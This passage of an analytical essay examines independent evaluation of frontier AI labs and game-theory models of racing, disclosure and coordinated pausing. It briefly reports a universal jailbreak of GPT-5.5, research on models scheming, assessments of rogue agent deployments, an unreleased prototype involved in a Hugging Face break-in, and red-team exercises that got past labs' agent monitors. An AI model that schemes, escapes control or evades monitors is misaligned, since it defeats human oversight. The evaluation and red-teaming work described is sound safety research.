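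The weak point is access, which both institutes get only through voluntary agreements with the labs. In April 2026 AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing them across the board, in only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI had no duty to wait for AISI or act on its findings.

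The US government can stop a release, but not through CAISI. In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. The Commerce Department houses CAISI and also administers US export controls, so a lab that volunteers a worrying result to CAISI is showing it to a department that could block the product. The public might well want the department to have that power, but it gives labs a reason to volunteer less.

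In theory, the European Commission is a stronger candidate than either institute, at least for models sold in Europe, because it has a legal right to demand access.

### Nonprofits and commercial firms

METR has become the default choice. It began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in 2023. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though labs give it access to models and free tokens, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

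Several labs had already done roughly what Suleyman asked half a year before his call. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Microsoft, gave METR access to their best internal models for a joint exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the companies' own agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The labs approved what METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeatable at regular intervals, whether or not a lab was about to release anything, which would close the gap Suleyman left around unreleased models.

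An evaluator that holds several labs' secrets is also worth attacking. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they did not access anything sensitive.

Apollo Research specialises in scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to co-operate. In December 2024 it reported that several of six frontier models were capable of this when testers strongly nudged them towards a goal. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that also covered pre-release versions. Apollo studies what models are inclined to do, which Suleyman's definition omitted. Like METR, it gets access to models only when a lab agrees.

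OpenAI has used groups like these since GPT-4, usually giving them early versions of a model before launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists outside tests of GPT-5 for autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. The testers chose their own methods, but because they were examining a model, they learned little about how the company behaved.

Commercial firms could supply more staff than nonprofits. Anthropic is working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and OpenAI has brought in Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. But a firm that hopes for repeat business has a reason to please its client. Goodfire's position is odder because OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire reportedly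 declined because it thought it could do more good on its own, which counts in its favour.

### Two designs from July 2026

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Suleyman, wanted a new organisation based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates Wall Street brokers. FINRA is funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the new organisation would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, open and closed models from any country would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

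Most board members would come from outside the industry. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026 and that other lab leaders agreed with the broad idea. The body could also co-ordinate a slowdown if testing revealed major risks, as Semafor notes.

This is the only design that would eventually give a third party the power to block a release. Mandatory funding would also make the evaluator more independent, because a lab couldn't punish it for being harsh by switching to another one. But the 30 days are tied to a planned release, so Hassabis's body would not have received the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment.

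Thirty days is also too short to find out how a lab trained and supervised a model. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took about 11 weeks. Thirty days may be enough to run existing tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed under a day to get through Zero Energy.

Elon Musk wanted the labs to review one another. In an interview with The Economist, recorded just before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, he proposed that leading companies hold a call every few weeks and give rivals a week or two of early access to new models. "Competitors can keep each other honest," he said. He would bring in the government only if a company failed to deal with a flagged security problem. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he doubted officials without deep technical knowledge could judge a release.

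Musk is right that rival labs have the expertise, since few people know better how to break a frontier model than the people building another one. They would also be keen to find faults. But they would gain from delaying a competitor's launch or copying the best features of its model. It is just as plausible that labs that review each other repeatedly would learn to go easy on each other. It's hard to call any of them neutral, least of all Musk and Altman, who have been fighting in court.

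Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats and vulnerabilities through their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Musk's xAI is not a member, and members don't show one another unreleased models. The Forum could spread a warning quickly, but running evaluations would require very different staff and access.

| Candidate | Access | Expertise | Funding | Publication | Power to compel |
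|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and AISI | Voluntary, mostly to models | Strong on hacking and other security risks | Taxpayers | Both have published results | None of their own |
| METR | Employee-like at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | Autonomy, monitoring, risk reports | Donations, plus free tokens from labs | Yes, after redactions | None |
| Apollo Research | Selected OpenAI models, data and staff | Scheming and sabotage | Mainly outside this comparison | Yes, after redactions | None |
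| Commercial firms | Whatever the contract allows | Varies by firm | Usually the client | Depends on the contract | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Threat information, no unreleased models | Members' own staff | Members | Mainly shares among members | None |
| Hassabis's body (proposed) | Models up to 30 days before release | Specialist technical staff | Industry | Not settled | Eventually, over US deployment |
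| Musk's peer review (proposed) | A week or two before release | Rival labs' researchers | Rival labs | Not settled | Only by calling in the government |

### Anthropic's terms

Labs and evaluators argued mostly about publication. Reuters reported in the week of 12 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. On 14 October METR countered by proposing private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The terms Anthropic announced the next day met much of METR's proposal.

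The six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The six have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team is kept separate even within METR, so colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its material.

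METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

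Only METR has these terms. Anthropic also offers a middle level of access, with similar publication rights but less information. A basic level covers narrow investigations, and evaluators at that level need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has basic access and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. All three levels would satisfy Suleyman's definition of coordination, including the basic level, where Anthropic can block publication.

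Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, since big banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he wrote in a comment in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Six people can't read everything a company like Anthropic produces, but they can choose what to look at, which gives staff a reason to behave as if the team might look at anything. A more basic difference is that a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose its examiners or end their visit.

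### OpenAI's terms

Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". OpenAI's November announcement offered something narrower. It gave each of four "embedded assessors" a defined project, with access to whatever saved model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and researchers the project required:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether tests or internal use have revealed such behaviour, and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it.
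- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment. A second project, on monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't tell the public about results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two hope to arrange another eight weeks or so in early 2027.
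- Goodfire is analysing models' internal workings during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication. In Apollo's case, redactions can cover the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

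That rule makes sense because employees can be wrong, but it also gives the company a say over undocumented staff knowledge, the kind of evidence outsiders most need. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages either, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

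Some of the harshest criticism came from three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." The three are in a dispute with OpenAI and so aren't neutral, but the published terms support their criticism. As thezvi observes, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Checking this was the main job of Amodei's embedded evaluators.

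There are now two answers to Suleyman's question about what embedded evaluation would look like. At Anthropic, it means a standing team that can follow its own leads. OpenAI's version resembles a set of research contracts, each giving researchers good access to one part of the company. OpenAI's approach may produce better science on a specific problem, but it is less likely to find problems that nobody anticipated when writing the contracts.

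### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how much depends on access. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of the remaining harm. The report included a review of the argument by Claude. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but thought its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

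METR's first review, from October, predated the embedded arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

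An outsider with one internal document could thus test whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and could tell the public if the private evidence looked worse. It could not discover anything that Anthropic had left out of the document or failed to notice. Assurance based on a model's limited capabilities also goes out of date quickly when capabilities are growing this fast.

METR had much more information, including extensive internal data, for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A lab's self-assessment would never reveal this sort of disagreement. But the disagreement only became public on 5 November, nearly four months after 15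 July, and METR's measure of model capability would have roughly doubled in that time.

Readers had to take part of the result on trust because of Anthropic's redactions, though METR could say whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but no other expert can check it.

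Hands-on tests leave less room for interpretation. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and in October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Getting past a monitor shows that it can fail, whatever the lab claims in its risk report, though a failed attempt would be much weaker evidence that the monitor works.

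### Are the evaluators too close to the labs?

Critics attacked METR's independence within days of Amodei's essay. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), drawing on the New York Post, focused on personal connections. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* added allegations about money. Both outlets are openly hostile to Anthropic's proposals, and their allegations vary in quality.

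The Blaze notes that METR came out of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, had been Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI. METR's own announcements confirm that it split from the centre in 2023. The housemate detail relies on the New York Post's reporting. A friendship between Amodei and the head of METR's former parent is a fairly distant tie by now.

Holden Karnofsky is a more serious case. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, and he works at Anthropic. Both outlets also report that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) confirms his job, listing him as one of the main report's four authors. METR wrote the independent review of that report. Neither outlet mentions this connection, though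 it looks closer than most of those they do mention.

The American Conservative says Open Philanthropy partly funds METR. METR's list of announcements includes support through the Audacious Project in 2024 and the $71 million in 2026, but doesn't mention Open Philanthropy, so the claim is unconfirmed. If it is true, METR has reviewed work by the co-founder of one of its funders, and should disclose that whenever it reviews Anthropic.

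The Blaze also objects that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties at university to effective altruism, a movement focused on finding ways to do the most good, and that several of her staff came from Oxford. Neither fact is much evidence about Anthropic. Shared beliefs can bias an evaluator, but it isn't obvious in which direction. People who worry a lot about AI might be too trusting of a lab that shares their worries, or too ready to find danger.

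The most striking allegation, that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, has the least support. It comes from The American Conservative. A Reuters report carried by CNA says only that Anthropic announced in September that it was working on a partnership with Accenture's Faculty, covering model evaluations and adversarial testing. The report gives no price and describes Anthropic's partnerships, other than the one with METR, as early-stage. The $1 billion figure shouldn't be treated as evidence until a contract or company filing confirms it.

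METR's publications are its best defence against the charge that it has been captured by the companies it evaluates. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, released in May 2026, found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR published its estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, while the company was preparing what could be the largest stock market flotation ever. A captured evaluator would have chosen a time or published a figure that suited Anthropic better.

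This is good evidence about METR's past conduct but weaker evidence about its arrangement with the labs. METR doesn't take Anthropic's money, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do its most valuable work, and it uses the tokens labs provide for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Anthropic's own conditions for an evaluator include both financial and operational independence. On present evidence, METR is financially independent, but it's harder to see how any evaluator whose access depends on the lab's goodwill could be fully independent in its operations.

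Replacing METR with people who know nobody at the labs would probably sacrifice a lot of expertise, because few people can do this work and many of them have met. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the lab would be more useful. Someone else could assign evaluators, rotate them and guarantee their access, so that they could write a critical report without risking their next invitation.

### The regulators' part

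That someone would most naturally be a regulator, and the labs have made the least progress on Suleyman's fourth obstacle. Both embedded arrangements are private agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary agreement that six US companies signed on 29 September. The Accord calls for independent assessment of safety controls, but because it is voluntary, it can't guarantee an evaluator's access if the company changes its mind.

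One candidate is Hassabis's idea of an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by mid-September. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that Hassabis's July essay prompted the talks and that they began before Coxon's resignation. Suleyman spoke warmly of standards bodies that same week, so he would probably support this one.

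A testing body could apply the same tests to every lab and eventually keep a dangerous model off the market, while embedded evaluators could see the models and training runs that never reach the market. A regulator would have to connect the two by deciding who qualifies as an evaluator, which findings must go to the government, and what a lab must do when an evaluator thinks it has crossed a threshold. METR reached roughly that conclusion about Anthropic in November, published a blog post, and left the company to decide what to do next.

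## Would disclosure make competition between labs safer?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange, which describes a collective action problem. A lab that takes more care delays its own products and uses its own computing power for tests, while everyone benefits from the lower risk. If its rivals don't do the same, it falls behind and is still exposed to any disaster they cause.

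Disclosure could make competition safer by showing each lab that its rivals are being careful too. It could also make competition more dangerous, because a lab that learns it is narrowly behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Researchers have modelled both effects. In their models, telling a third party how capable an AI system is does little by itself, but disclosure helps if the third party can assure rivals that a lab is keeping its promises or can hold the lab to them.

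### How knowing more could raise the risk

The best-known warning comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

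Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.6, a team that does this always beats a fully careful one, however capable the careful team is. If μ is 3, capability usually decides the race.

A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

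Suppose there are two teams and neither knows any capability, including its own. They have no reason to behave differently, so both choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

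s = μ/(2e),

with s capped at 1.

Now suppose both capabilities are public, and call the gap between them Δ. To overtake the leader, the team behind must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The team behind therefore gives up the chase as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which means that s is no greater than Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

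s = Δ/e,

again capped at 1. Both results agree with the paper's general formulas.

With μ = 0.6 and e = 1, s is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70% when no lab knows any lab's capability, including its own. When capabilities are public, s equals the gap between the labs. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 0.6 is 0.2, so the average risk is 80%. Close races are the most dangerous, with a 95% risk when the gap is 0.05.

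This looks bad for disclosure, but Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case that best fits real labs, where each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. With two teams, each then sets s to its own capability divided by 1 + e, up to the cap. The table applies their formulas to four examples.

| Range of capability, μ | Enmity, e | Risk if nobody knows anything | Risk if each team knows only its own capability | Risk if everything is public |
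|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 40% | 73% | 60% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

In the first row, the whole increase from 70% to 80% comes from teams learning their own strength, and publishing the results to rivals adds nothing. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that AI researchers didn't know their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. Labs now test their models constantly, so the useful comparison for them is between the last two columns.

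That comparison depends mostly on μ. Disclosure does no harm and may help when μ is small, but it roughly doubles the risk when μ is 3. A team that knows only its own strength cuts corners when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Once capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if their capabilities are close. A frontier lab's position probably depends much more on its chips, data and researchers than on the weeks it could save by skipping tests, which suggests a large μ. If so, the model is a reason to be wary of Musk's plan to let rivals examine one another's models before release.

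### What the third party would have to do

Suleyman asked labs to disclose information to responsible third parties rather than to rivals. If the third party keeps the information to itself, each lab still knows only its own capabilities, and the risk in the first example stays at 80%. Confidential disclosure avoids the harm that publication can do, but in this model it has no benefit until the third party acts.

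If the third party could stop any team whose safety level was below 0.9, the winner's level would be at least 0.9 and the risk of disaster would be at most 10%, whatever the teams knew about each other. A minimum standard also removes the collective action problem, because a careful team no longer loses to a reckless one.

To enforce that standard, though, the third party would have to observe each team's precautions (s), and Suleyman's definition covers only capability (c). Two teams of equal capability can take very different precautions, and a report on capability wouldn't show which one was taking too few. Amodei's embedded evaluators would come much closer to observing s.

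The model leaves out a good deal. It assumes a single race in which teams choose their safety level once, while real labs release new models every few months and can change their precautions at any time. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but an unreleased prototype took part in the Hugging Face break-in. The model also assumes that knowledge of capabilities affects teams only by tempting them to take risks. In practice, a lab can't guard against a hacking ability it hasn't discovered, so the zeros in the column for total ignorance aren't a reason to avoid testing.

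### When openness helps

Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, where state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, rather than enmity. Each k is a state's capability minus its safety level, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

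Openness may lead states to compete less if they discover that they are far apart, or to abandon safety to win if they discover that they are close. In one simulation, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is higher. When luck plays a large part, a state gains little by cutting corners, so even close rivals who can see each other stay fairly careful.

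One historical example from Emery-Xu and colleagues favours an outside verifier. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, hoping to make the United States give up, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials had no way to check and privately feared that they were far behind, so they built missiles as fast as they could. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to their 40. A credible count might have prevented much of the build-up. The space race, however, suggests that credible information can also intensify competition. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik was public and genuine, the two countries were closely matched, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These examples illustrate the theory but can't really test it, since the researchers chose cases that fit. They do suggest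 that a boast nobody can check is a particularly bad kind of disclosure.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as developers become surer of the route to the goal. They point out that physicists kept publishing work on nuclear fission while estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and that secrecy and haste increased as the estimates narrowed. In 2023 they could still cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress has since become much faster and steadier, which suggests that the race is highly decisive and that publishing who is ahead would be dangerous. But labs tend to match each other's abilities within months, so a small lead has not yet won anyone the race. That could change if AI systems that improve their successors turn small leads into large ones.

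There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also paid more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference.

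In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but this was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. The participants were not running AI companies, and their unsafe moves endangered only themselves. Still, they reacted more clearly to their rival's conduct than to the size of the risk, so showing labs that their rivals are behaving safely may be more useful than showing them who is ahead.

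### Catching a lab that speeds up

In the two race models above, each side chooses its safety level once. Real labs can watch each other and punish cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses this with two profit-seeking firms that can each develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, below 1. There is no risk as long as the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

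If the danger is low compared with the profits from getting ahead, the firms race. If it is high, the equilibrium is pacing rather than racing at full speed. In between, either is possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh then add secrecy by assuming that a firm's rival sees a new model only when the firm deploys it, after a delay L. Each firm keeps to the safe speed as long as its rival appears to, and races permanently once it sees that the rival has cheated. A longer delay gives a firm that cheats more time to build a lead before its rival responds.

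A worked case shows how much the delay can matter. It uses the profit and discount rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever a firm goes beyond the safe level. On their scale:

- pacing for ever is worth 0.400 to each firm
- cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival sees it at once, so neither firm cheats
- cheating is worth 0.417 if the rival never finds out, so both are tempted

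Pacing holds up to a break-even delay of about 0.61 units of time and collapses above it. These units are abstract and don't correspond to a number of months.

This is the best theoretical argument for something like Suleyman's proposal. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking a firm's internal progress. But the benefit depends on the rival finding out, so an evaluator that reported only to the lab or to a discreet official wouldn't deter cheating unless the official could punish it. The evaluator would also need to report faster than METR did in its November review of Anthropic's July models.

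An evaluator might avoid the conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' result by announcing only whether each lab was keeping to an agreed pace, and not how capable its models were. Rivals would learn about cheating, so they could respond to it, but they wouldn't learn the size of the gap between them. Knowing the gap might tempt them to cut corners on safety.

In this model, transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure it. Both firms racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay, so somebody still has to get the labs to start pacing together. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, and that only deployed models are dangerous. The second assumption looks wrong after Hugging Face.

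Partial transparency may even backfire. In their July paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can't restart, and that each firm suspects its rival might be the kind that never stops. Under these assumptions, better monitoring means each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At middling levels of trust, speeding up detection can at first prevent an early stop, and make one possible again only once detection is fast enough. Labs can restart after a pause, so this problem is probably less serious for them, but Altman and Zuckerberg could each still decide to wait.

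### Four kinds of race

Whether disclosure helps depends on what a lab would do if it knew for certain that its rival had paused. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, addresses this question for two states choosing between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Its model has four main quantities: the capability gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of the AI, and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. It sets the value of a safe win at 1 and measures the cost of losing control against that. In the model, pausing makes a state slower but completely safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys.

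Four outcomes are possible:

- **Safe Harmony:** the cost of losing control is so high that both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- **Trust:** each state wants to pause if the other does, and to race if the other races.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the state behind races to overtake it.

The table below applies their formulas to two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty. It shows one state's payoff for each combination of the two states' choices.

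| Cost of losing control | This state's choice | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Race | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

At a cost of 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although they would get 0.50 each if both paused. Disclosure can't fix this problem, called Preemption, because a state with perfect proof that its rival had paused would still race in order to win.

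At a cost of 3, a state wants to pause if it knows its rival has paused, and races only if it expects its rival to race. This is the Trust range, where a reliable third party would be most valuable. With these settings, it runs from a cost of about 1.6 to about 8.9. Above that, both states pause whatever they expect the other to do.

But if one state has a clear lead of 0.3, enough to win about 95% of races in which both take equal care, it prefers to pause whatever the other does. The state behind keeps racing, even with proof that the leader has paused, unless it rates the harm of losing control above about 3.9.

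Leaders' beliefs about winning can also take them out of the cooperative range. An opinion piece in The New Indian Express quotes President Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and points out that this belief sets the advantage of winning to its maximum. If the advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, Trust begins at a cost of about 0.8.

Labs differ in important ways from the states that Roussel and colleagues write about. Several AI companies can earn money at the same time, so coming second is less disastrous for them, which favours cooperation. But there are more than two frontier labs, and Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to make a pause harder to sustain. In their model, each side also chooses only once and lacks the option of strengthening its safety work while continuing to develop AI, which is roughly what Amodei wants labs to do. Two of the researchers work at the Future of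 Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. That is a reason to look closely at their assumptions, but the formulas are public and simple to check.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the view that a large enough danger will eventually make competitors stop. In its model, players race however large the catastrophe is, because they would lose too much by waiting and coming second. This is plausible if a lab expects its rivals to take the gamble anyway, since its own restraint would then save nobody. It is less plausible when a lab can see its rivals stopping and knows they can see whether it stops too.

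### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, designed a scheme that would turn test results into joint action. They were both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further training of that model, along with the development and deployment of similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
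3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and puts safeguards in place, perhaps with outside help.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the weakest, labs publish their results and pause voluntarily under public pressure. In a stronger version, labs sign a contract with financial penalties for breaking it, though such a contract might breach competition law. In the third, they share an auditor. In the strictest, the law requires labs to test and pause, and a regulator enforces it. Alaga and Schuett think governments should eventually adopt the legal version, but consider the shared auditor the most promising compromise between what would work and what labs might accept.

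With a shared auditor, each lab signs a separate contract with the same organisation, which tests all the labs' frontier models. If a model fails, the auditor tells the other labs, which have promised to pause similar work, and no lab resumes until the auditor agrees. Labs would thus disclose their capabilities to a third party, as Suleyman wants, and the contracts would specify how they respond to a failed test. Rivals would learn that a model had failed, and perhaps guess what it could do, but their promise to pause would limit their ability to exploit the news.

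The scheme also changes the incentives behind the collective action problem. One lab's dangerous model would take time and money from every lab, so each would have a reason to share safety research with the others.

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that only METR could serve as the labs' shared auditor. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two labs already share an auditor in a loose sense. But the published terms don't give METR the right to warn one lab about another's models, or commit either lab to pausing. Anthropic also separates the embedded team from the rest of METR, which suggests that the arrangement isn't meant for passing warnings between labs.

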